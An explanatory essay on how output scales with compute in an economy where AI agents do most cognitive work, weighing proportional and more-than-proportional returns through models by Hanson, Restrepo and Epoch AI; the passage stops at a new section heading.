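# Returns to additional compute when AI systems perform most cognitive work

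## What it means to double compute when AI does the work

Compute is the amount of calculation that computer chips carry out, counted in operations. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) buy enormous quantities of it, both to make AI systems and to run them. While people do most of the thinking in an economy, compute is one tool among many. If AI systems come to do most of that thinking, buying chips becomes similar to hiring staff, and it matters a good deal how much work the extra chips add.

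Suppose a software company in that position owns 10,000 chips, which run 10,000 AI agents. Each agent is a running copy of a trained model that carries out long tasks with tools such as a code editor. The agents design, write and test nearly everything the company sells, and a few dozen people decide what to build. If the company buys 10,000 more chips, it might finish less than twice as much software in a year, because the new agents duplicate the old ones' work or wait for the same few people to approve their work. It might finish more than twice as much if it uses some of the new chips to make a better model. The better model might also write programs that no number of its predecessors could have written, and then comparing the amount of software finished would be the wrong way to measure the change.

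No company fits this description completely, though the leading AI developers are moving towards it. By mid-August 2026, the research staff at OpenAI were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). AI developers are also already making purchases on this scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in its running list of findings, *Our latest work*, that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

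### Training, inference and effective compute

Developers use training compute once, to produce a model. They feed the model billions or trillions of examples and adjust the strengths of its internal connections to improve its outputs. The largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Inference compute is used to run the model afterwards, and the total grows with every task.

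A better algorithm gets more out of the same chip, so researchers also use the term effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If the software company's engineers find a way to reach the same answers with half the operations, they double its effective compute without buying any hardware. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year. They multiply three annual growth factors: 1.5 for the compute a dollar buys, 2.5 for investment in hardware and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down. At the same rates, physical compute alone takes about 21 months to grow tenfold, so it helps to know whether a claim about "ten times the compute" refers to physical or effective compute.

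The number of operations is also an imperfect guide to the number of agents. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 while the raw compute of its chips grew by a factor of only 2.6. The question is therefore clearer if we hold the algorithms and the type of chip constant and double the number of chips.

### Four ways to spend the increase

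The simplest use of 10,000 new chips is to run 10,000 more copies of the model. A trained model is a file, so an extra copy needs only the hardware to run it. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the resources used to train a model can afterwards run millions of instances of it. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, concluded from projected shipments of the memory that AI chips need that the hardware made over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable current models. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the range as 33 to 171 million at once.

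Converting chips into an equivalent number of workers requires a conversion rate. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* compares the number of tokens (short pieces of text) a company's models process in a day with the number a person processes while reading, thinking and writing. It estimates about 7 million digital workers for OpenAI in 2025. That figure covers only tasks the models could already do, which is a large restriction because someone who can do only a tenth of a job contributes less than a tenth of what an employee does.

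The company could instead keep the number of tasks the same and use twice as much compute on each. Models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and writing more steps often improves the answer. A model can also make several attempts and keep the best. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from using compute in these ways and from refinement after the initial training. They also note that the extra steps are sometimes irrelevant or repetitive, in which case the extra compute is wasted.

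A third use of additional compute is to run AI systems faster. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, describes a leading company that uses 6% of its compute to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second. Those copies would produce as many words as 50 million agents working at a human pace. The two workforces would answer customers' letters at the same rate, but the faster one would finish a long proof 50 times sooner if each step depended on the one before. The larger workforce might finish such a proof no sooner than one of its agents working alone.

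Finally, the company can train a better model. This takes the longest to bring benefits, and a larger model usually needs more operations for each word, so the company can run fewer copies. In practice companies do several of these things together. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that roughly half of AI chips are used for training and half for inference, so that doubling the total doubles both. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* questions whether the same chips can serve every purpose in turn. It argues that most of the big cloud companies' compute goes to serving customers, and that the profits from those customers have to pay for training and experiments.

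### Capability, output and the ladder of returns

These uses of compute have different effects, and calling them all "more intelligence" causes much confusion. Capability is how hard a task a model can do. Output is how much useful finished work it produces, such as working software, proofs and research results. Extra copies may raise output but, as Genewein and colleagues point out, they don't make the individual model more capable, although a well-organised group of copies may manage what one cannot. A better model raises capability but may add little output if the company's customers want only simple programs. Usage also differs from output. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) advises finance directors to measure the work accomplished, because a model with cheaper tokens may need more attempts and more human review.

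The elasticity of output with respect to compute is the percentage rise in output that follows a one per cent rise in compute. If output Y depends on compute C through a power law, Y = aCⁿ, the elasticity is the exponent n, and it stays the same at every scale. Doubling compute then multiplies output by 2ⁿ, and doubling output takes 2^(1/n) times as much compute.

The futurist Ramez Naam ranks the possibilities from returns that accelerate to returns that nearly stop. The table below illustrates them with numbers. The exponents of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 are Naam's examples, while the exponent of 1.2 and the starting score of 50 are just illustrations.

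| Returns | Result of doubling compute | Compute needed to double the result |
|---|---|---|
| More than linear (exponent 1.2) | 2.3 times | 1.8 times |
| Linear (exponent 1) | 2 times | 2 times |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | 1.41 times | 4 times |
| Power law, exponent 0.2 | 1.15 times | 32 times |
| Power law, exponent 0.1 | 1.07 times | 1,024 times |
| Logarithmic (score of 50, plus 5 points for each tenfold increase) | 51.5 points | 10 billion times |
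| Saturating | A gain that shrinks towards nothing | Possibly no amount is enough |

In the logarithmic case, the elasticity falls as the total grows. In the example, it starts at about 0.04 and halves by the time the score reaches 100.

Even with a low exponent, output can grow quickly if the input does. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, an exponent of 0.5 multiplies output by 3.2 every year, and an exponent of 0.2 multiplies it by 1.6, which would be very fast growth for an ordinary industry. These rates last only as long as effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year.

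The same system can also show different returns to compute depending on what is measured. Suppose a model gains five points on a test with each tenfold increase in compute, and every five points let the company complete ten times as much paid work. The score is then logarithmic in compute, while the output is exactly proportional to it. A flat-looking curve of test scores therefore can't show how output responds to compute unless we also know how output changes with each point.

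### What counts as a jump

A discontinuity is a gain far larger than the preceding trend predicts for the same increase in input. People use the word for at least three different events and often confuse arguments for one with arguments for another.

One kind of jump is in capability per unit of compute. Suppose each doubling of training compute has let the software company's model write slightly longer programs, and the next doubling takes it from small utilities to whole operating systems. If customers want only small utilities, output hardly changes. If the company needs eight years to pay for that doubling and adds the compute gradually, there is no abrupt change over time either.

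Output can jump after a small gain in capability even when the model improves predictably. Suppose the company's reviewers must check all code until the agents' error rate falls below a set limit, and they have time to read only a tenth of what the agents write. The error rate has been falling on trend for years. When it passes the limit, the checks stop, and the company can release ten times as much software with a slightly better model. The increase can still take years. If the limits differ slightly between products, and the model takes six years to get from the loosest limit to the strictest, the tenfold rise takes six years.

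Whether progress jumps over calendar time depends on how fast the inputs arrive. A company that receives in one month the chips it expected over five years will see a burst of progress, even if compute translates into capability, and capability into output, exactly as before. Such a burst may not require new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes AI systems that improve the algorithms behind AI, with each improvement speeding up the next, and finds that they could create far more advanced systems within months without any increase in computing power. Effective compute would grow rapidly in that scenario, but its relation to capability could stay smooth.

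### Why it matters who does the work

None of this would have mattered much to an ordinary firm twenty years ago, because its employees limited what it could produce. Chips were part of the firm's equipment, and by the standard reasoning, which 80,000 Hours gives, a factory twice as big with the same number of workers doesn't make twice as much.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) considers an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive work a person can, and assumes that robots soon do the physical work as well. Its production function is Y = A F(K, L + M), where Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is ordinary capital such as buildings, L is human labour and M is machines, counted in the same units as people. Because M is added to L, the effect of doubling M depends on how large it already is relative to L. If there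 are 1,000 people and machines equivalent to 10 more, doubling the machines raises the workforce from 1,010 to 1,020, or about one per cent. If the machines are instead equivalent to 100,000 people, doubling them nearly doubles the workforce, from 101,000 to 201,000. Output need not double as well, since the buildings and laboratories in K may not have grown.

In other formulas, output requires some human labour. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) multiplies the inputs instead of adding them, and gives AI labour its own elasticity. Doubling AI labour then multiplies output by the same factor however little human labour remains, but output is zero with no human labour. Adding and multiplying reflect different assumptions about how well AI can replace the last human contributions, and neither formula is evidence for its assumption.

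The change may not require full automation. In the model of *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), labour stays scarce until automation passes a threshold, then becomes less scarce even though people still have to perform some of the tasks. OpenAI, describing its own laboratory, expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. Which outcome a company sees depends on whether its remaining people can keep up with the agents.

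Once compute sets the size of the workforce, there are four competing views of how adding more affects output. The first is that output grows in proportion to compute, because twice as many chips can run twice as many AI workers, who produce about twice as much if their equipment also doubles. Others expect output to rise faster than compute, because more chips can both run more workers and train better ones. A third view, which relies on a comparison between humans and chimpanzees, is that each tenfold increase in compute brings abilities that smaller systems lack entirely. Naam argues that output rises more slowly than compute, because additional agents contribute less and less to the hardest problems.

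## The case that output rises in proportion to compute

The simplest reason to expect proportional returns is the replication argument. Suppose the software company with 10,000 agents sets up a duplicate of itself in another city, with as many agents, the same equipment, equally good managers and its own customers. The duplicate doesn't depend on the original, so it can finish as much software, and the two together produce twice as much. Sharing what they learn might raise their output further, and they can always work separately if cooperating would lower it. Economists say that production has constant returns to scale when doubling every input doubles output.

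New human employees differ from existing ones and take years to train, but a copied AI model has exactly the skills of the original. As Epoch AI puts the argument, labour limits economic growth, and nobody can double the human population in a year, but companies can double their chips. OpenAI's spending on compute rose from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. If AI can fully replace human workers, the workforce could grow at a similar rate.

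The replication argument doesn't require the AI to improve. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, separates two effects of additional effective compute: more digital workers for tasks AI can already do, and a larger share of tasks it can do. The replication argument needs only the first effect. But it also requires every other input to double, and a company that only doubles its chips has doubled one input. Defenders of proportional returns therefore have to explain where the other inputs come from.

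### Turning training chips into workers

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the size of the potential workforce in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. In his example, the chips used to train a model can then run it at 40 million forward passes a second. A forward pass is one run of the model's calculation, which in a language model produces one token.

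His result follows, for example, if a training run uses 3 × 10²⁷ operations over ten million seconds, or about four months, and one forward pass takes 7 × 10¹² operations. The training chips must then perform 3 × 10²⁰ operations a second, so they can make about 43 million passes a second. That is enough for more than four million copies that each produce ten tokens a second. For GPT-4, a smaller and earlier system, *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate that the training chips could run about 300,000 copies at ten words a second.

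A token may be worth much less than a moment of human thought. Davidson considers the possibility that an early system needs a thousand forward passes to match one second of a researcher's work. He replies that the workforce would still be very large. Forty million passes per second would equal the work of 40,000 researchers who never stop, or about 170,000 who work a 40-hour week. The leading AI companies at the time had hundreds of people on such research. He also argues that later systems will match an expert's second of thought in a few passes, so the adjustment will no longer be needed.

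The conversion rate from compute to digital workers is very uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI falls to about 100,000 if we divide the company's compute by an estimate of the human brain's. But at either rate, doubling the number of chips doubles the number of workers, so the uncertainty affects the size of the workforce but not the elasticity. More efficient software also adds workers. In Davidson's example, running the model ten times as efficiently turns 30 million workers into 300 million.

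The number of copies grows more slowly than compute if the company also trains a larger model. Developers commonly enlarge a model and its training data by the same factor, so 100 times the training compute produces a model about ten times as large. Each forward pass then takes about ten times as much compute, so 100 times as many chips can run only about ten times as many copies, though each copy is more capable.

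Davidson presents it as intuitive that research output would rise in step with the number of researchers, but he also gives the economists' objection that something other than thinking would hold progress back. The extreme form of this objection is that no amount of cognitive labour could more than double or triple the pace of progress. He thinks nobody knows which view is right, because few fields have ever received a huge increase in labour while their other inputs stayed the same.

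### Hanson's economy of emulated minds

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy in which hardware becomes skilled labour almost at once. Its workers are emulations, or "ems", computer models of particular human brains that can do the same mental work as the people they copy. In his IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, he suggested that the first such machine might cost many billions of dollars, its first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Employers would train a few workers intensively and copy the best.

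In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), Hanson explains why an economy of brain emulations ("ems") would grow faster than an industrial one. An industrial economy has diminishing returns to machines because it can't add skilled people as fast as it adds machines. In an em economy, factories can make workers as fast as machines, so labour and capital grow together and the diminishing returns disappear. Most growth then comes from having more of both, and less comes from better technology. He estimates that such an economy could double in size in a month or less.

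In *The Age of Em*, Hanson bases his estimate that the economy would double every few weeks on the time today's factories need to produce their own mass in goods and on the speed-ups in growth that came with farming and industry. The estimate depends little on fast thinking and not at all on superhuman intelligence. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that Hanson's equations don't describe an agent smarter than any human. That makes them a fair test of what adding more minds can do without the gains from better training.

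The equations give less than proportional returns, however. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, wrote them down in 1998, with output as

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ.

Here A is technology, L is people plus the machines that replace them, K is other capital and M is ordinary computers. He chose cautious values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02 for the three exponents and assumed that the price of computers halves every two years. In this model, the economy grows by 4.3% a year without machine workers, doubling in 16 years, and by 45% a year with them, doubling in 18 months.

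Hanson's exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input multiplies output by only 1.7. Once machines make up nearly all of L, doubling the computers and machine workers while other capital stays fixed multiplies output by about 1.2. The equations imply that compute doubles roughly every ten months and output every 18 months. This fast growth comes from cheap computers and rapid investment, so it wouldn't show that Hanson's later account of the returns was right.

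### Restrepo's growth model

The most careful version of the proportional case comes from Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, treats the economy as a long list of kinds of work. People or computers can do each kind, and the amount that gets done is

X = L + Q/α.

L is the number of people doing that work, Q is the compute devoted to it and α is the compute needed to replace one person. If it takes five units of compute to replace an accountant, 500 units do the work of 100 accountants. Restrepo assumes that AGI exists, which in his model means α is finite for every kind of work. He also assumes that the total stock of compute grows without limit.

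He then divides work into two types, bottleneck and supplementary. Output can't rise indefinitely unless the amount of bottleneck work, or the value of an extra unit of it, also rises indefinitely. His possible examples include energy production, logistics and science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level while the economy grows, and its price never becomes extreme. He suggests that crafts, hospitality and even academic economics may be supplementary.

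Computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work. Suppose people alone keep doing one such task while compute expands all the others. The supply of that task stays fixed, so an extra unit of it becomes increasingly valuable. At some point a unit of compute adds more to output there than anywhere else, and firms in a competitive economy move compute to that task. The same incentive never develops for supplementary work, so people may keep doing some of it permanently.

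In an example with invented numbers, a company's software output is the square root of the product of the amounts of writing and checking. Replacing one person takes one unit of compute in writing or four in checking. The company has 100 people, who all check code. Up to 400 units, it uses all its compute for writing, and doubling the compute raises output by only 41% because the amount of checking stays the same. Beyond 400 units, the company gets more output if agents also do some of the checking. Output then rises linearly with total compute Q, as (Q + 400)/4, where 400 is the compute that would replace the 100 people.

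| Compute, before and after doubling | Output, before and after | Output multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 100 → 200 | 100 → 141 | 1.41 |
| 400 → 800 | 200 → 300 | 1.50 |
| 1,600 → 3,200 | 500 → 900 | 1.80 |
| 10,000 → 20,000 | 2,600 → 5,100 | 1.96 |

Restrepo proves the general version. When all work is bottleneck work, output becomes Y = A(Q + H), where Q is compute, H is the human workforce measured in the compute needed to replace it, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Supplementary work that people keep doing adds to output only up to a fixed limit. Output is linear in compute as soon as computers do some of the work in every bottleneck, and it becomes nearly proportional once Q is much larger than H. After automation, the contributions of compute and people add together instead of multiplying each other.

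The example assumes that the company already knows how to automate checking and lacks only the compute. If it discovers the method only after it has 10,000 units, output jumps from 1,000 to 2,600. In Restrepo's account, the transition is smooth when compute is scarce and has sudden jumps when algorithms progress slowly, but the economy ends up in the same place either way.

Wages follow from the same formula. Each person in the example saves four units of compute, each of which would produce a quarter of a unit of output, so the person earns one unit of output. That wage stays the same however much compute the company buys, so labour's share of income falls from half at 400 units of compute to below 4% at 10,000. In the full model, labour's share falls towards zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of compute.

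Restrepo nevertheless argues that workers as a group earn more than they did before any automation, because they could always withdraw and produce as they used to. He concedes that this argument fails if they would have to compete with AI for other scarce resources. In *Discussion*, a commentary on his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) add that today's economy is already partly automated, and that moving from there to full automation may not benefit workers. In Hanson's equations, wages fall as fast as the price of computers. The two models differ because compute grows faster than output in Hanson's, which lowers the value of each unit of compute and of each worker it could replace.

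### What has to be true for the result to hold

Restrepo's result requires constant returns to compute and labour alone, with no third input in short supply, and it holds technology fixed. When he lets compute do scientific work as well, output eventually rises in proportion to Q^(1 + 1/β), where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, so returns are more than proportional. Thompson and colleagues also object that he takes the growth of compute as given, when chips may improve more slowly and AI may remain more expensive than people at many tasks for a long time. That could delay the proportional stage by decades, but it wouldn't change how much doubling compute would raise output once the economy reached that stage.

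Replication also requires the new agents to have independent tasks. In the formula X = L + Q/α, doubling the compute always doubles the work it does, so the thousandth agent on a project is as useful as the first and no two agents ever make the same discovery. Restrepo assumes this without defending it. The assumption is reasonable for 10,000 agents serving 10,000 separate customers, but much less so for 10,000 agents working on one operating system, where the returns to extra agents need to be measured.

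Hanson's *Brain emulation economies* reports that doubling a city's population tends to raise productivity by 10% per person, so total output rises to about 2.2 times its previous level. He expects brain emulations to do even better, because they can meet in virtual offices and avoid most traffic congestion. The figure suggests that large groups of workers can find enough separate things to do. But it is weak evidence about adding workers to a single project, because a city twice as large also has about twice as many buildings and businesses, and productive people may choose to move to large cities.

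The case also depends on demand for the extra output. A larger economy pays out more income, mostly to the owners of compute, so someone can afford to buy it. Thompson and colleagues doubt that doubling the output of everything would double its value to buyers. Richer people shift their spending towards things like healthcare and entertainment, and they can reach a point where they want no more of some goods. Restrepo gives no argument against this. A company whose customers have all the accounting software they want could move its agents to medical research. This supports the case for the economy as a whole more than for any one market.

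He does answer the objection that customers will insist on human service. He argues that an AI therapist might need far more compute to make up for the missing human touch, but that with enough of it, few patients would refuse the better treatment. Thompson and colleagues reply that compute can't replace athletes, because human struggle is part of what spectators pay for. They also show that the economy can still grow without limit as long as AI can do some set of tasks that is sufficient for growth. In Hanson's equations, if jobs that only humans can do keep an exponent of 0.05, the economy doubles in 27 months instead of 18.

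The assumption that no input stays fixed is the hardest to defend. Restrepo deals with physical work by treating Q as a bundle of compute and energy that can also control machines, and he expects AGI to expand the supply of land and energy. Combining them in one bundle obscures a difference in timing, because a developer can run millions of copies of a new model at once, while building millions of robots would take years, according to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*. Thompson and colleagues say the result holds only if AI can replace materials, space and energy as well as workers. They give rare earth minerals as an example of an input that labour can't readily produce.

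How much a fixed input limits output depends on how easily the economy can use less of it. If scarce materials enter the production formula with an exponent of 0.1 and every other input doubles, output rises 1.87 times. After ten doublings, it has risen 512 times instead of 1,024. If each product needs a fixed quantity of the material, output stops growing when the supply runs out. *Brain emulation economies* accepts that raw materials and land on Earth will eventually run out, but argues that emulations have enormous room to grow before those limits matter much. If so, returns could stay close to proportional for many doublings, though an economy that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times larger after a year.

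## The case that output rises faster than compute

In the replication argument, the software company's new chips run the same agents as its old ones. A company that trains its own models can also use some of the new chips for training. Writing for Epoch AI in March 2025, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued that this makes output rise more than proportionally with compute.

A developer pays for training once, and every copy of the model benefits. That justifies using tens of thousands of chips to train a model even though each running copy needs only a few dozen. Nobody could justify spending that much on educating one person. Suppose the software company uses half of its 10,000 chips to train models and half to run agents. If it doubles its chips, it can run twice as many agents and also use twice as much compute to train the model they share. Each chip running the better model does more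 work, so output more than doubles.

Economists similarly argue that research has increasing returns, because extra researchers improve the technology that everyone else uses. Training gives AI systems a second source of increasing returns, even if nobody discovers a better algorithm.

### From two assumptions to an exponent

Epoch AI writes output as f(T, I), where T is the compute used to train the model and I is the compute used to run it. The derivation first assumes that running twice as many copies of the same model doubles output, whether or not that is true in practice. Then

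f(T, I) = g(T) · I,

where g(T) is the output from each unit of inference compute.

The other assumption is that training and inference compute can replace each other at a steady rate. If the company divides its training compute by x, it can keep output the same by multiplying its inference compute by x^c:

f(T, I) = f(T/x, I · x^c).

The number c is how many orders of magnitude of inference compute make up for a loss of one order of magnitude of training compute. If c is 1, a model with a tenth of the training compute needs ten times as much inference compute to do the same work. If c is 0.5, it needs about three times as much.

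Setting x equal to T reduces the training compute to 1, so f(T, I) = f(1, I · T^c). By the first assumption, this equals g(1) · I · T^c. Since g(1) is a constant, output is proportional to I · T^c. Doubling the number of chips doubles both I and T, which multiplies output by 2^(1 + c).

| Value of c | Output after doubling all chips | Increase in chips needed to double output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 2 times |
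| 0.5 | 2.8 times | 1.6 times |
| 1 | 4 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.5 | 5.7 times | 1.3 times |

If c is 0, better training saves nothing and the result is the same as in the replication argument. If c is 1, one per cent more chips give about two per cent more output, whether the company owns a thousand chips or a million. The formula implies that output rises smoothly as chips are added.

The company gets the full gain only after it has trained the new model for as long as the old one. Until then, it gains only the extra copies. The formula also measures the amount of work done at a fixed quality. If better training lets agents write the same programs with a tenth of the inference compute, the company can write ten times as many. But it can't run more agents with compute it uses to have each agent think longer about harder programs. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* makes the related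 point that a developer can run fewer copies of a model whose performance depends on heavy inference.

### How training replaces inference

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) measures several ways to make this exchange. One is to train a small model for longer. For a given amount of training compute, developers get the best model by training on roughly 20 tokens of text for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). If they expect heavy use, they can train a smaller model on far more text, so that it reaches the same quality but takes less compute to run. The paper estimates that about 16 times the training compute can cut inference compute to a fifth, which makes c about 0.6.

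Developers can also prune a model by removing its least important connections and retraining it. In the largest case that Villalobos and Atkinson examined, this cut inference compute tenfold but required about five times the training compute. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a more capable one, so the more capable model's abilities take less compute to use.

Other techniques save training compute by using more inference compute. A game-playing program can search through more possible moves before choosing one. In the board game Hex, Villalobos and Atkinson found that weaker programs could make up for a tenfold cut in training with about 40 times as much search. A language model can reason for longer or make more attempts. If attempts are easy to check, as with a computer-checked proof, a million times the inference compute can replace a thousandfold difference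 in training. If they are hard to check, about 28 times the inference compute replaces a tenfold difference, and adding more can't replace a larger one.

The rule of thumb for trading training compute against inference compute depends on which one is being cut. Cutting inference compute tenfold takes 10 to 100 times the training compute, so c is between 0.5 and 1. Cutting training compute tenfold usually takes 10 to 100 times the inference compute, so c is between 1 and 2. The lower range applies to a company deciding whether to train more.

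Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* works out how a developer should divide its compute, under the simplifying assumption that ten times as much training compute cuts the inference compute needed for the same work to a tenth. A developer that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could then do the same work with 10 units for each, or 20 in total instead of 101. More generally, if ten times the training compute divides the inference compute needed by 10^c, total compute is lowest when training gets a share of c/(1 + c), which is half when c is 1.

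Actual spending is roughly in line with this. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, based on press reports, gives Anthropic's 2025 costs as $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference. If that split minimized total cost, c would be about 1.5. The split is weak evidence about c, though, because the training figure covers all research and development compute, and a company that expects to grow trains for future customers as well as present ones.

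### Did reasoning models change the exchange rate?

In late 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which writes a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Reasoning models make much better use of inference compute, so they might have changed c.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared models on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match models that used 111,300. He puts c at about 1.4, but those token counts differ by a factor of 14, which makes c about 1.2. Larger models also use more operations per token. If the models with more training compute were about three times as large, the smaller models needed only about 4.5 times as many operations to match them, and c would be about 0.7. The two groups may also differ in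 other ways, such as how recent their algorithms are.

The answer may depend on the kind of training. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord looks at reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, 100 times the inference compute raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times the RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ten times the RL compute thus has about the same effect as three times the inference compute, so c is about 0.5. For pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, Ord uses older estimates that a hundredfold increase in compute has about the same effect as a thousandfold increase in inference compute, so c is about 1.5.

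RL looked much more efficient at first because developers had used so little compute on it. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. This nine per cent increase in training compute reduces the inference compute needed by two-thirds, which would put c above 10. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and RL loses this advantage.

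Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's slopes come from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis. It also cites smaller experiments in which one RL method improved scores more than twice as steeply as another. Doubling the slope in Ord's comparison would raise c from 0.5 to about 1. These objections are a good reason to distrust any precise value of c, but they don't show that the leading developers have achieved a value near 1.

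More recent experiments also support combining the techniques. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted formulas to 106 small models to find the best use of fixed training and inference budgets. They found it best to train much smaller models for much longer than usual and have them make many attempts at each problem. They then trained such models, which beat conventionally trained ones. But all the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct, even if nobody could tell which one.

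However, longer reasoning is not always the better use of compute. In *Scale or Reason?* (2025), small reasoning models wrote answers 7 to 15 times as long as those of ordinary models of the same size. For the same training compute, larger ordinary models were more accurate, although the gap narrowed on open-ended mathematics. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) tested 19 models and found that accuracy stopped rising after a certain amount of reasoning. When a problem was too hard for the model, no amount of inference compute could make up for the missing training.

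Most of these estimates put c between 0.5 and 1.5, about the same range as before reasoning models. Even at 0.5, doubling the total number of chips multiplies output by 2.8. But the estimates come from tests and games, and c could be quite different for finished software or research.

### Why a limited exchange is enough

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can usually trade training compute for inference compute, or the reverse, over only a few orders of magnitude. Beyond that, no amount of one kind can make up for a shortage of the other. A company that doubles both together never has to move far from its current balance, so this limit doesn't restrict the argument to a few tenfold increases in chips.

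Suppose c is 1, and the company can exchange training compute for inference compute only while it uses between one and four times as much for inference as for training. It starts with one unit of each. Running four times as many copies raises inference to four units and quadruples output. The company can then double training to two units and halve inference to two without changing output, which leaves it with twice the original compute and four times the original output. Repeating both steps brings it to four units of each and 16 times the original output.

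This argument depends on still being able to trade training compute for inference compute as models grow. Villalobos and Atkinson found that the range of this tradeoff stayed the same for training small models longer and widened for pruning, but that the tradeoff through search disappeared as game-playing programs approached perfect play. Once a model does a task perfectly, further training can only reduce the cost of doing it.

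The compute needed to write a program also has a floor. Epoch AI points out that a computer can't produce an original token with less than about one operation, so output per chip can't rise forever. Suppose c is 1 and the company's agents can never write a program with less than a thousandth of the inference compute they use now. They reach that floor after the number of chips has doubled about ten times. By then, output has risen about a millionfold, compared with a thousandfold under proportional returns. After that, output rises only in proportion to compute.

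*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth (2025)* objects that even if training and inference compute multiply each other's effects, test scores still show diminishing returns. This is compatible with the formula, because output can grow much faster than test scores. The diminishing returns would be a problem for the formula if customers wanted only harder tasks.

### Falling prices and the evidence from revenue

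The derivation also leaves out prices. If the software company writes four times as many programs but has to halve its price to sell them, its revenue only doubles. 80,000 Hours expects competition and the falling value of additional AI to reduce revenue in this way, but argues that these forces have so far been too weak to cancel the increasing returns. It estimates that the leading AI companies' compute has grown by a factor of three to four each year and their revenue by a factor of four to five. The midpoints of these ranges imply an elasticity of revenue with respect to compute of about 1.2.

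Better algorithms may explain that result without any increasing returns from training. If they tripled the efficiency of the chips each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, effective compute grew about tenfold and the elasticity was only about 0.64. But revenue understates growth in work when prices fall, and Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. We therefore can't tell from revenue whether output has risen faster than compute.

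### An economy in which chips make chips

If AI systems can manufacture chips, the extra output becomes extra compute. Epoch AI illustrates this with an economy whose only product is chips. They never wear out, and the economy uses a fraction q of them for training and the rest for making more chips. If K is the number of chips and T is all the training compute used so far, then

dK/dt = (1 − q) · K · T^c and dT/dt = q · K.

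The first equation gives the rate at which the economy adds chips, and the second gives the rate at which training compute accumulates. In the example, the chips are split evenly between the two jobs, and K and T both start at 1. The table below shows how long each doubling of the chips takes, treating the model's unit of time as a year.

| Doubling of the chips | Months if c is 0 | Months if c is 1 |
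|---|---|---|
| First | 16.6 | 12.6 |
| Second | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Third | 16.6 | 5.2 |
| Fourth | 16.6 | 3.6 |
| Fifth | 16.6 | 2.5 |

The economy grows at a constant exponential rate if c is 0, but its growth rate keeps rising if c is 1. The later doublings would then feel abrupt to people living through them, though the same smooth equations produce them all.

Epoch AI describes each doubling of the chips as also doubling the training compute, which would double the growth rate if c is 1. In the equations, however, each later doubling multiplies the growth rate by only about 1.4, because training compute takes time to accumulate and faster growth leaves less time for it.

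With c at 1, the number of chips becomes infinite after a little over three years. Genewein and colleagues call this pattern hyperbolic growth and note that limits in real systems normally slow it long before that point, producing an S-shaped curve. The chip economy has no such limits because it leaves out factories, materials and energy. It also leaves out better chip designs, which could speed up growth. 80,000 Hours estimates from past data that doubling investment in chips has increased computing power about fivefold. But it also estimates that AI data centres use about 1% of the world's electricity, so seven more doublings of computing power at the same efficiency would take more electricity than the world now generates.

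## The case that each tenfold increase brings a jump in capability

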